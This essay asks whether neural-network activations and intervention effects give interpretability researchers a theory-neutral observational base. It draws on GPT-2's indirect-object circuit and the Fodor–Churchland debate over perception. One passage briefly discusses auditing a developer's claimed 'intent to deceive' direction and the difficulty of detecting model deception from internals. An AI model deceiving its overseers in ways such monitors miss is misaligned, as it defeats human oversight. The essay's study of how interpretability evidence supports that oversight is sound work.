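# Whether raw activations and causal interventions give interpretability a theory-neutral observational base

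## What interpretability researchers measure and what they say about it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers write the training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work it out by examining the network's internals. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, run it on any input, and change any intermediate value to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's observations as exact and its experiments as perfectly reproducible, and contrast this with sciences in which the measuring tools limit precision.

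Researchers add an interpretation to the numbers they measure when they write that one part of a network detects repeated words or that another copies names. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether the evidence used to test a hypothesis is independent of the theories people bring to it. For neural networks, the question is whether two researchers with different theories about a network still share measurements that could settle their dispute.

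### How a transformer computes its output

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A single run of the model from input to output is called a forward pass.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds its result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture this way and compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers interact only through it. The vector at each position has hundreds of entries in small models and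 can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and these are the only parts that move information from one position in the text to another. For each position *i*, a head computes a weight *a* for that position and every earlier one; the weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output at position *i* is then the weighted sum

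output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*, over all positions *j* up to *i*,

where *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j* and *W* is a matrix that training has fixed. The weights determine where the information comes from, and *W* determines which information it is and in what form it arrives. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a word, they mean that the weight on that word is large.

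The second block is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers. The outputs of this function are called neurons. A second matrix turns them back into a vector, which the MLP adds to the stream.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Every head and every MLP only adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum with one term for each of them. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this sum to split each logit into direct contributions from the model's parts. In GPT-2 small the split is only approximate,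 because a rescaling step comes just before the final matrix.

### The indirect object task

Researchers still often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, although it is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They keep using it, and one task in particular, because they can compare new results with many earlier ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task. The model receives a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and things. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Experiments are needed to determine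 whether GPT-2 small does anything similar.

The usual measure for this task is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In an invented example, "Mary" gets a logit of 15.0 and "John" gets 11.5, so the logit difference is 3.5. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John" (*e* to the power 3.5). At zero the two names are equally probable, and below zero the model favours "John". If some part of the network raises both logits by 2, the difference stays at 3.5. The measure therefore captures the model's preference between the two names and is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a change that only makes a name likelier than a pronoun.

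Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a success rate of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. A difference in scoring alone could produce this gap, since on some sentences the model may rank "Mary" above "John" but a third word above both.

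### Measurements and descriptions

Researchers take three kinds of measurement from a network. An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of the network computes for a given input, such as the output of one attention head at the last word. An attribution score is the number a stated method gives for how much a word of the input, or a part of the network, contributed to the output. Many of these methods need a reference input, or baseline, for comparison. An intervention effect is the change in output when a researcher overwrites an activation during a run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as overwriting the activation with one from a run on a different input. In ablation, the new value is zero or an average.

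Researchers can use the logit difference to express the effect of an intervention as a single number. *ObserverBench* (2026), which still uses the indirect object task as a test case, defines the effect of an ablation as the logit difference in the untouched run minus that in the altered run. Suppose the untouched run has a logit difference of 3.5. If overwriting a head lowers it to 1.2, the effect is 2.3, and the head was supporting the right answer in that setting. If overwriting the head raises it to 4.6, the effect is −1.1, and the head was working against the right answer.

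Researchers make claims about what a head or a neuron represents only when they add descriptions, of which there are two main kinds. One is the feature label, a verbal statement of what a neuron or a direction in activation space stands for, such as "positive sentiment" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network and for the property of the input that it supposedly represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A recorded activation is a fact about a vehicle, and a feature label assigns a content to that vehicle.

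A circuit description states which parts of a network carry out a task and what each part does. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In outline, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

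The description of the Name Mover Heads also goes beyond any one measurement. Wang and colleagues identified three heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, because replacing their direct contribution to the output sharply reduced the logit difference. Their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59. The label "name mover" also implies that these heads copy names. To test this, Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good support for the label, though the test covered only names.

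A label can also be used for a mechanism that the experiments behind it did not show. The S-Inhibition Heads got their name because replacing their signal to the Name Mover Heads made those heads attend more to "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from the language model GPT-5 that gives the S-Inhibition Heads a different mechanism, suppressing the logit of "John" at the final position.

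### Theory-laden observation

The philosophical worry about evidence is called theory-ladenness, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker sense, an observation is theory-laden if its use as evidence depends on general claims that might be false, and this is true of all observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer. A doctor who takes a reading as the patient's temperature relies on claims about how such thermometers behave, even if the doctor has never thought about them. If those claims are false, the reading loses its value as evidence.

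The stronger claim is that people with different theories make different observations. In *Patterns of Discovery*, the philosopher Norwood Hanson (1965) imagines two microbiologists looking at the same prepared slide. The first sees a clot left behind by poor staining. The second sees a Golgi body, an organ of the cell, and asks why this staining technique should produce artefacts when others reveal genuine organs. On Hanson's account, people do not first take in a bare pattern and then add an interpretation, so he finds it too simple to say that the two see the same thing and interpret it differently. He does grant that they must see the same thing in some prior sense, or they would have nothing to disagree about.

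How much that prior sense includes varies from case to case. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested gases by mixing them with another gas in a tube over water and noting how far the water level moved. Priestley believed this change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Lavoisier came to believe it measured oxygen, which Priestley said did not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still reported the same water levels. Their readings were theory-laden in the same sense as a thermometer's, yet both men accepted them. In the 1980s, much of the dispute between the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland was about whether that is enough to call an observation neutral.

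### Two researchers and one attention head

Two papers describe head 10.7 of GPT-2 small differently. Wang and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people. The logit difference went up, so the head had been pushing against the right answer. They named it a Negative Name Mover Head and speculated that it helps the model to "hedge", which would reduce the loss when a prediction is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the head on ordinary web text. By their account, if earlier parts of the model are about to predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except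 this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Ravi, each take one of these ideas further than the papers do. Ines holds that head 10.7 reduces the model's confidence in general. Ravi holds that it suppresses repetition, and that any moderating effect on confidence is a by-product. Their theories make different predictions for sentences where the model confidently predicts a word that has not yet appeared. Ines expects the head to lower that word's logit, and Ravi expects it to have very little effect. They could run the experiment today, but it would help settle their disagreement only if both accept the measurement and agree that it bears on the question.

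Unlike Hanson's microbiologists, the two researchers have a number they can hardly avoid accepting. The protocol is the full list of choices that determines a measurement: which model, sentence and head to use, what to put in place of the head's output, and how to score the result. Once they have fixed it, the computer will print the same number for both of them, whatever they believe about hedging.

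But a person has to choose the protocol, and Ines and Ravi may choose differently. The sentence about three unrelated people, for instance, removes the information that one name occurred twice but keeps the grammar. Someone who suspected that the head responds to grammar would want a different replacement and would probably get a different number, which would be just as exact and reproducible. So the precision that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe does not by itself make the measurements neutral. They similarly say that researchers can agree on the data and the statistics and still disagree about the interpretation because their underlying theories differ.

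Who is right matters little for a head that moves names around. But one of the field's goals, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is to monitor AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour. Williams and colleagues treat detecting deception from a model's internals as an open problem that depends partly on whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. Suppose a developer finds a direction that is active whenever a model gives false answers, and labels it "intent to deceive". An outside auditor suspects that it only tracks fiction and role-play. If the auditor can reproduce the activations and intervention effects without first accepting the developer's label, they can look for a test that would separate their accounts, as Ines and Ravi can. If the measurements count as evidence only for someone who already shares the developer's view of the model's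 aims, the auditor has no independent way to check the claim.

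## The dispute between Fodor and Churchland over neutral observation

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, thought scientists with rival theories can still see the same things, because perception works without access to most of what a person believes. Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind and science, thought every observation presupposes some theory, and that people can improve their observations by learning better theories. They debated this in *Philosophy of Science* in 1984 and 1988.

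Fodor was interested in observation largely because it can settle arguments. In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), he points out that arguing from premises gets nowhere unless both sides accept the premises. The more they disagree about, the fewer premises they share and the harder it becomes to settle anything. If both sides can look, they don't need to agree on premises first. Fodor defends observation as neutral in the sense that two people with the same perceptual psychology will generally observe the same things given the same stimulation, however much their theories differ.

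Working scientists often use the word "observe" more loosely. An experimenter who reads reaction times off a clock says she observed them, because her experiment takes the clock for granted. Once someone suspects the clock is broken, it becomes doubtful whether she did. Fodor grants that observation in this sense depends on theory and changes as instruments improve. His own claim is about a boundary that human psychology sets between what people can perceive and what they have to infer.

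### Inference without access to every belief

A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the visual system has to select one arrangement out of the many that could have produced that image. Psychologists such as Jerome Bruner and Richard Gregory described this as a kind of problem-solving, in which background knowledge rules out unlikely arrangements. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn took their experiments to suggest that scientists who adopt a new theory come to see the world differently.

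Fodor accepts that perception involves inference but denies that Kuhn's conclusion follows. An inference can use only the premises available to it. For a scientist's theories to shape what she sees, perceptual inference would need access to those theories. For observation to depend on theory in general, perceptual inference would need access to nearly everything she believes. Fodor thinks a well-known illusion shows that it doesn't have such broad access.

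The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the line, as on a double-headed arrow, and on the other they open outwards. Most people who grew up in Western cities see the line with open fins as longer. According to the textbook explanation that Fodor uses, the visual system treats the figures as corners seen in depth. Folded fins look like the outside corner of a building, jutting towards the viewer, and open fins look like the far corner of a room. Both lines take up equal space on the retina, so the line with open fins would have to be longer if it were further away, and it therefore looks longer.

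Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one as longer than the other, and knowing that the figure is a flat drawing does not stop her from seeing it in depth. Visual processing therefore uses some general background information about corners and distances but not her belief that the lines are equal. Fodor adds that, as far as he knows, all the standard illusions persist in the same way.

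Fodor concludes that perception is inferential but encapsulated, meaning that it is cut off from most of what the perceiver believes. His example is the system that recognises sentences in a stream of sound. It needs a grammar of the language, since nouns have no characteristic sound, but Fodor proposes that it uses only the sound and the grammar. If it used all of a listener's expectations, it would have trouble with a sentence about Winnie-the-Pooh in the middle of a philosophy lecture, yet people do hear such sentences. An animal that perceived only what it expected would also be in danger whenever its expectations were wrong.

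The illusion supports only part of this theory. It shows that visual processing does not use everything a person believes, so the fact that perception involves inference does not by itself make observation depend on theory. It does not show which beliefs have no influence. Fodor says he would bet that physics is among them, in which case people can observe that something is red but must infer that it is a proton. Similarly, a listener can observe that an utterance contains the word "the" but must infer that the speaker means to deceive someone.

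### Looks, beliefs and long training

People who know the Müller-Lyer illusion still see unequal lines, but they believe the lines are equal. Fodor therefore separates how things look from what people come to believe by looking, and claims neutrality only for how things look. On his account, the perceptual systems produce hypotheses about what is out there, and the rest of the mind checks these against everything else the person believes. Two scientists can therefore see the same thing and form different beliefs about it. Neutral observation in this sense can still be wrong, since the equal lines look unequal to everyone who is subject to the illusion.

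Fodor also distinguishes two ways beliefs or experience might affect perception. Synchronic penetration would be an immediate effect, as when a person learns that the lines are equal and they start to look equal. The lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal, which is evidence against this kind of effect. Diachronic penetration would be a slow effect of training or experience over weeks or years, and Fodor accepts that some must occur. Children who grow up in China learn to perceive Chinese, so hearing speech cannot depend on inborn information alone. He suspects that such effects stay within narrow limits, perhaps inborn ones, and that studying astronomy would not stop the sun from appearing to move across the sky.

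Fodor thinks this is all an account of science needs. Hanson, whose two microbiologists see different things on one slide, had complained that scientists could hardly disagree as they do if they all made the same observations. Fodor replies that they could, because evidence never determines a single theory. He thinks agreement is harder to explain. Scientists often see that the predictions of a theory they like have failed, and people with opposed theories often agree on which experiment would decide between them and on how it came out. This would be very hard to understand if how things look depended mainly on theory.

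### Churchland's stricter definition

Churchland (1988) replies in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* that encapsulation would not make observation neutral even if Fodor were right about it. Unlike Fodor, he counts an observation judgement as theory-neutral only if its truth does not depend on the truth of any general empirical assumption. The visual system's treatment of corners and distances amounts to such an assumption, and it remains one even though everybody shares it and nobody can give it up. Churchland calls this shared condition a "universal dogmatism", which he says would last only until a mutant or an alien appeared with different assumptions built in.

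He adds that the main problem is choosing between theories without neutral observations, rather than people's difficulty in understanding each other. Someone who has learned two competing theories and can see the world in terms of either would still face this problem, even though she understands herself perfectly well.

In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, Fodor (1988) says he had asked under what conditions people with different theories can still agree about what they see, and that nobody was offering a guarantee of truth. He concedes that the information built into vision is a bias, but it concerns how solid objects project onto the retina, and almost no scientific dispute depends on that. People can even discover the bias and correct for it using observations it does not affect. For example, the fins make one line look longer, but they do not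 change which mark on a ruler its end reaches. Fodor classes the worry about the aliens as "Merely Baroque".

### Attention, inverting lenses and musical training

Churchland also thinks that encapsulation is false as psychology. He says that people looking at an ambiguous drawing, such as the duck-rabbit, quickly learn to switch between the two ways of seeing it at will, by changing their assumptions about what it shows. He takes a stranger example from Gregory. A folded card of a single colour stands upright with one inner face slightly in shadow. The viewer closes one eye and imagines the fold pointing towards them instead of away. When the shape appears to flip, the shadow starts to look like a difference in the card's colour.

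Fodor answers that believing a drawing to be a duck does not make it look like one. Viewers make it flip by looking at a different point or by waiting. He compares this to a man who claims he can control his heart rate at will, then explains that he speeds it up by touching his toes a hundred times. Viewers can choose which shape they see in the card by such means, and its apparent colour then changes whether they want it to or not. They cannot choose which drawings are ambiguous or what the alternatives are.

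Fodor admits that attention is a "wild card" in his account, so he claims only that people with normal vision who attend to the same thing will probably see it alike. Scientists who plan a decisive experiment together also have to agree on what to attend to, such as where a dial's needle points rather than the colour of its numerals. This concession matters because people often use their theories to decide where to look, so two researchers who would see the same spot alike may still collect different observations.

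Churchland's main evidence for the slower effects of training is a series of experiments with lenses that turn the visual world upside down. People who wear them are badly disoriented at first, even though they know exactly what the lenses do. Within about a week of moving around and handling things, they adjust, and the impression that the world is upside down reportedly fades. When they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again. Churchland argues that an assumption as deep as which way is up has changed within days. He adds that no one in his tradition ever claimed that a new belief changes perception at once, and that Kuhn had stressed long apprenticeship.

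Fodor replies that this is one of the few cases where anyone should expect perception to be adjustable. Children have to keep recalibrating their reach as they grow, because the distances and angles between eye, hand and object change. People who wear the lenses learn to reach down for what looks up, and experiments by Richard Held and Joseph Bossom found little adaptation in subjects who were wheeled around passively and could not act on what they saw. Fodor argues that Churchland needs a case where learning a theory such as physics reshapes what people see, and he doubts that there are any. His reply is strong, since two physicists with opposed theories would presumably adapt to the same lenses in the same way.

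Musical training looks more like the case that Fodor asks for, because musicians learn a theory as well as a skill. Churchland says that a trained listener recognises notes and chords directly and hears a structure in a piece that other people miss. He says people could equally learn to hear pitches as frequencies, which would let them work out a car's speed without seeing it. If the car's hum is at 262 hertz as it approaches and 220 hertz as it drives away, the true frequency is about halfway between, at 241 hertz. The shift of 21 hertz is about 9% of that, so the car is moving at about 9% of the speed of sound, or roughly 65 miles an hour.

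Fodor objects that the example assumes what it should prove, namely that training changes what people hear and not just what they know about it. He says Churchland would have to show that musical theory changes perception itself, that the change comes from the theory and not from hours of listening, and that someone who learned acoustics instead would end up hearing differently. Churchland had not shown any of this. The listener in Churchland's car example does not clearly help his case either, since she could hear just what everyone else hears and know better how to use it.

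Churchland also argues from anatomy that many nerve fibres run from higher brain areas back towards the senses, which is not what one would expect if perception were sealed off. Fodor answers that nobody yet knew what the fibres do, and that perception only has to be "encapsulated enough" for observers to settle their scientific disputes by looking. He thinks the evidence favours him over the short term, but he calls the question open for long-term training and says that philosophers will have to wait for the data.

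### Caloric and the meaning of a report

Much of Churchland's case would apply even if perception were completely rigid and everyone had the same sensations in the same circumstances. He argues that the same sensation could still prompt different judgements in people who had learned different concepts, and that sensations by themselves cannot support or refute a theory because, unlike judgements and reports, they are neither true nor false. Fodor answers that perceptual systems deliver more than raw sensations. In his view, their outputs are already judgements about how things appear, such as that one line is longer than another, and these can be true or false.

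Churchland illustrates the point with an imaginary society whose members believe that hot objects contain a fluid, caloric, under high pressure. When they touch a hot kettle, they feel, without any conscious reasoning, that its caloric pressure is high. One of them, the philosopher Jerry Caloric, puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, which feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. He knows why this happens, but the illusion persists, so he concludes that judgements of caloric pressure are theory-neutral. Although caloric does not exist, his reasoning has the same form as Fodor's.

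Fodor replies that his thesis was about experiences, not the words people use for them. If the society gave up caloric for the modern theory of heat, people would describe the lukewarm bucket differently, but it would still feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. He recognizes that Churchland could object that scientists have to agree on reports as well as experiences, and reports use words. But the fable shows only that some descriptions change with theory. To rule out neutral reports, Churchland would have to show that every description does, including "the dial is pointing to the 7" and "the fluid has turned pink".

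Churchland has a general argument for that conclusion, which rests on a theory of meaning. Every judgement applies concepts. A concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of beliefs, and any such network is a theory, at least about what kinds of things there are. So every judgement presupposes a theory, including the judgement that the fluid is pink. In support, he considers a word that figures in no general beliefs. Applying it to an object would neither imply nor conflict with anything else the speaker thought.

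Fodor accepts that people always use words against a background of beliefs, but denies that those beliefs determine what the words mean. In his view, the sentence "this is F" is meaningful simply because it is true if the thing is F and false otherwise. In the earlier paper, he had suggested that "white" might get its meaning from its connection with white things. His argument about truth assumes that "F" already refers to something, but Churchland was asking how it comes to do so. Fodor in turn says that Churchland would be assuming his own theory if he insisted that beliefs must determine what "F" refers to. The 1988 papers do not resolve this disagreement, and in the 1990s the two philosophers took up a related one over whether people, or neural networks, with different patterns of activation can share a concept.

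### Two standards of neutrality

Fodor and Churchland mean different things by "theory-neutral", as McCauley and Henrich (2006) point out in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*. For Fodor, an observation is neutral between rival theories if people on either side would make the same observation in the same conditions, so its neutrality depends on which theories are in dispute. Churchland calls an observation neutral if it is free of assumptions, meaning that its truth doesn't depend on any general empirical claim, whichever theories are in dispute.

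An observation can easily meet Fodor's standard and fail Churchland's. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed on the water level in the tube, but the reading was useful to them only if certain general claims about tubes and gases were true. An observation that is neutral between rival theories can even be false. Two chemists who disagree about phlogiston will agree, when they compare the Müller-Lyer lines by eye, that one is longer, although the lines are equal in length.

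If neutrality means freedom from assumptions, Churchland's opening objection is enough to show that observation is not neutral. Fodor concedes that perception contains a bias, and a judgement that relies on a bias is not free of assumptions. Churchland does not need the lenses or the music here. The network theory of meaning would also support his conclusion, and he notes that a weak version is enough, in which at least part of the meaning of every observation report depends on general beliefs. But if neutrality requires freedom from assumptions, no thermometer reading is neutral, and neither is any observation that has settled a dispute, so an observation's failure to meet this standard does not show whether it could settle the next one.

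If neutrality means that the two sides of a dispute can agree on what they observe, Churchland's objections are much weaker. A built-in assumption about depth undermines neutrality only if the dispute is about that assumption, or if the assumption distorts what the two sides want to compare. Inverting lenses show that perception can change, but it changes through moving around in the world, not through holding a theory. Musical hearing would count against Fodor only if people trained in rival theories heard the same chord differently, and Churchland offers no such case.

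Churchland's caloric fable still has some force. A believer in caloric and a believer in molecular motion cannot both accept the report that a kettle has a high caloric pressure, though they can both accept that it feels hotter than the one beside it. The lesson is that people who disagree about caloric need to word their reports without mentioning it. They can usually do this, but only if someone notices that the word presupposes the theory, which nobody in Churchland's society does.

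The argument from meaning is the most serious threat to Fodor's standard. In its strong version, the meaning of each word depends on all of a speaker's beliefs. Two people who disagreed about anything would then mean different things by "pink", and no report could be common ground. The weak version, that some of the meaning depends on some general beliefs, does not have this consequence. Priestley and Lavoisier could share all the beliefs that give "the water has risen" its meaning and disagree only about gases. Churchland needs the strong version to show that rivals cannot share observations, but his argument about the isolated word supports at most the weak one, because it shows only that a word has to figure in some beliefs.

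Fodor does not always keep to his own standard. McCauley and Henrich point out that he borrows a phrase from Churchland to suggest that perception may be neutral enough to give people a "theory-neutral foundation for knowledge". His arguments support the more modest claim that particular disputes can end in agreement because the people involved see alike in the respects that matter. A foundation would have to be secure against disputes that nobody has yet raised, including those about the information built into vision.

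### Evidence on who sees the illusion

Fodor's standard requires people to see alike, which psychologists can test. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits had fieldworkers show the Müller-Lyer figures to people around the world. McCauley and Henrich use the results from 17 societies against Fodor. The measure is how much longer the line with the folded fins must be before people see the two lines as equal. It was 19% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, 1% for adult San foragers in the Kalahari, and zero for Suku children in the Congo. Segall and his colleagues thought that people who grow up among carpentered rooms and buildings learn to see the angles in these figures as three-dimensional corners.

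Children's scores closely followed those of adults in the same society (a correlation of 0.81), and among Americans the strength of the illusion hardly changes between the age of 20 and old age. McCauley and Henrich infer that childhood surroundings shape this part of vision, which then stays fixed. That would make the illusion, Fodor's favourite example, a case of diachronic penetration. They grant that the data show neither synchronic penetration nor any lasting effect of experience in adults. They compare the illusion to the difficulty native speakers of Japanese have in hearing the difference between English *r* and *l*, which also depends on where they grew up. If they are right, some adults see some things differently from others, which is a difficulty for Fodor, and they cannot change this, which is a difficulty for Churchland.

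The data have since come under heavy criticism. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that culture almost certainly does not create the illusion ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cite guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food and chose the line with the open fins when the two were equal. The illusion also works with curves or dots in place of fins. In one experiment, blindfolded people who felt raised lines experienced the illusion about as strongly as people did by sight (30% by touch, 28% by sight). Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children in India who had been blind with cataracts since early infancy. Within hours of seeing clearly for the first time, all nine picked the line with the open fins as longer.

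Amir and Firestone also went back to the original records. Segall's team had discarded many participants whose answers seemed confused, including more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu sample moved closer to the Western ones. One fieldworker reported an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers. The evidence also counts against the carpentry explanation, since only two of the samples lived mainly in round houses, and the Bété of the Ivory Coast, who were among the least susceptible, lived in rectangular ones.

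These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the illusion exists only where people build with right angles. They also weaken Churchland's argument that, on the textbook explanation, people acquire the illusion by learning to judge size at a distance, so people trained differently should not have it. Children who have only just begun to see have had no such training. The findings are weaker evidence on whether upbringing affects the illusion's strength, because a tendency everyone is born with could still vary in degree.

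That question remains open. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared how people in British and American cities, a growing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages see several other illusions. They report profound differences, including in effects that psychologists had assumed to be universal, and present their results as a challenge to Amir and Firestone. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* had already reported a large difference with the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. Of the British and American participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional Namibian villages saw only circles or saw them first. Since both readings are possible, the difference may lie in what people attend to, a factor Fodor had allowed for.

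All these studies compare people who grew up in different places, whereas Fodor's claim is about people who hold different theories. The evidence on that claim is more favourable to him. Raftopoulos (2001), in *Is perception informationally encapsulated?*, distinguishes sensation, perception and observation. He agrees with Churchland that knowledge affects observation, but argues that perception, which comes before observation, supplies a substantial amount of information that does not depend on theory. He also argues that perceptual learning does not show that beliefs influence perception. In 2016 Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed a large body of experiments that seemed to show that beliefs and desires change what people see. They concluded that none gave compelling evidence, because the effects could be on judgement, memory or attention.

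One experiment separates the slow effects of learning on perception from the immediate effects of belief. When meaningless symbols replace some of the letters in a word, practised readers who view it from far enough away seem to see real letters. Amir and Firestone regard this as an unusually good candidate for a cultural effect on perception, since it depends on years of reading a particular script. Firestone then put such words into a sentence about a woman who "w##t to the doctor for a w##t on her foot". Readers knew that the sentence called for "went" and then "wart", but they reported seeing "west" both times.

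## Applying the modularity argument to measurements of a network

Fodor had to rely on illusions to argue that beliefs do not influence perception, because nobody can inspect the visual system and list what it uses. Researchers who record activations can read the recording code. Like Fodor's sentence recogniser, a recording function uses only a short, fixed list of inputs. These are the network's weights, the input tokens and the name of a hook point, the place in the computation where a researcher reads or replaces an activation. Ines thinks head 10.7 lowers the model's confidence and Ravi thinks it suppresses repetition, but the function has no input through which either theory could affect the result.

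The recording code is also more stable than a human sense. Years of training might change how things look to a person, but the code works the same way however experienced its user is, unless someone edits it. If someone does, other people can compare the two versions.

### Where a researcher's theory can enter

When researchers study a network, their choice of hook point is the nearest equivalent to attention, the "wild card" in Fodor's account. Someone who suspects the attention heads will record those heads and may never find out what the MLPs were doing. But researchers can write down their hook points, along with the rest of the protocol, and compare them, which is easier than checking whether two people looking at a slide are attending to the same spot.

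Training an instrument on a hypothesis is similar to the slow training of perception. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, in the hope that each direction matches one concept. An alignment map is a learned transformation that matches parts of an activation to the variables of a proposed algorithm. The researcher's theory affects all three through the choice of examples and design, but once trained, they return the same numbers to everyone.

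Feature labels correspond to perceptual beliefs, which draw on everything a person thinks. A researcher who labels a direction "intent to deceive" may draw on the examples she has seen, what she knows about the model's training, and her opinion about whether models have intentions.

| Fodor's account of perception | Work on a network | Can a researcher's theory affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual system | Recording code | No, unless someone edits the code |
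| Attention | Choice of hook point | Yes |
| Long-term effects of training | Probe or sparse autoencoder | Yes, during design and training |
| How things look | Measurement under a stated protocol | Only through the choices above |
| Perceptual belief | Feature label | Yes, at any time |

### Activations as instrument readings

The analogy has a serious weakness because nobody perceives an activation. Fodor's argument was about human senses, and he granted that observations made with an instrument depend on the theory of the instrument. He also thought that people can only infer some things, such as the behaviour of extreme ultraviolet light, because their senses cannot detect them. The same is true of activations. In Fodor's sense, Ines and Ravi both see only the numeral 1.2 on a screen. They have to infer that it has anything to do with head 10.7, and that inference relies on claims about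 the software.

Churchland argues that instruments can change observers themselves, and that people who use infrared scopes or phase-contrast microscopes for years learn to see the world with them. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has studied thousands of attention maps might come to see at a glance that a head copies names. These maps are grids whose shading shows how strongly a head attends to each word. Fodor's reply to a similar argument about reading also works here. He says people read by making educated inferences from shapes their eyes can already detect, and that Churchland has no evidence that learning to read alters the perceptual system. A beginner and an expert can both see which squares in the grid are dark, though the expert knows better what to conclude from them.

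Encapsulated code is therefore not a full substitute for an encapsulated sense, because people share their senses involuntarily but share an instrument only as long as both sides trust it. An instrument can still help settle a dispute nearly as well as a sense can if neither side doubts the premises it depends on.

A plain recording relies on few premises: the file contains the right model's weights, the code copies the vector that the next operation uses, and the arithmetic is correct. None of these premises concerns repetition or confidence, so Ines and Ravi can both accept them. They can also test some of them, for example by writing the recorded vector back into the same place and checking that the output stays the same. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give researchers' complete access to a network as one reason to expect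 more progress with networks than with brains.

Kästner and Crook also compare individual methods for explaining AI systems to measuring tools in the life sciences, each of which picks up only certain information. An EEG, for instance, measures electrical potentials but cannot show the brain's structure. People can trust such a tool and still disagree about what it measures. In a case Williams and colleagues discuss, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a probe to tell true statements from false ones and described this as extracting a language model's "internal belief". Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these probes often learned features that correlated with truth in the training examples but not necessarily elsewhere. Anyone who runs the same probe on the same activations will get the same scores, but someone who doubts that the scores measure belief is in the position of Fodor's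 experimenter with the suspect clock.

The design of a sparse autoencoder can include the theory under dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using one commits a researcher to the view that features are sparse (only a few are active at a time) and linear (each corresponds to a direction). Two common designs, TopK and JumpReLU, add the assumption that a feature's activation is not usually both small and important. Two researchers might disagree about whether a model represents the days of the week as seven separate directions or as positions around a circle. A sparse autoencoder describes every activation in terms of directions, so finding some is poor evidence against the circle.

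### Vectors and reports about vectors

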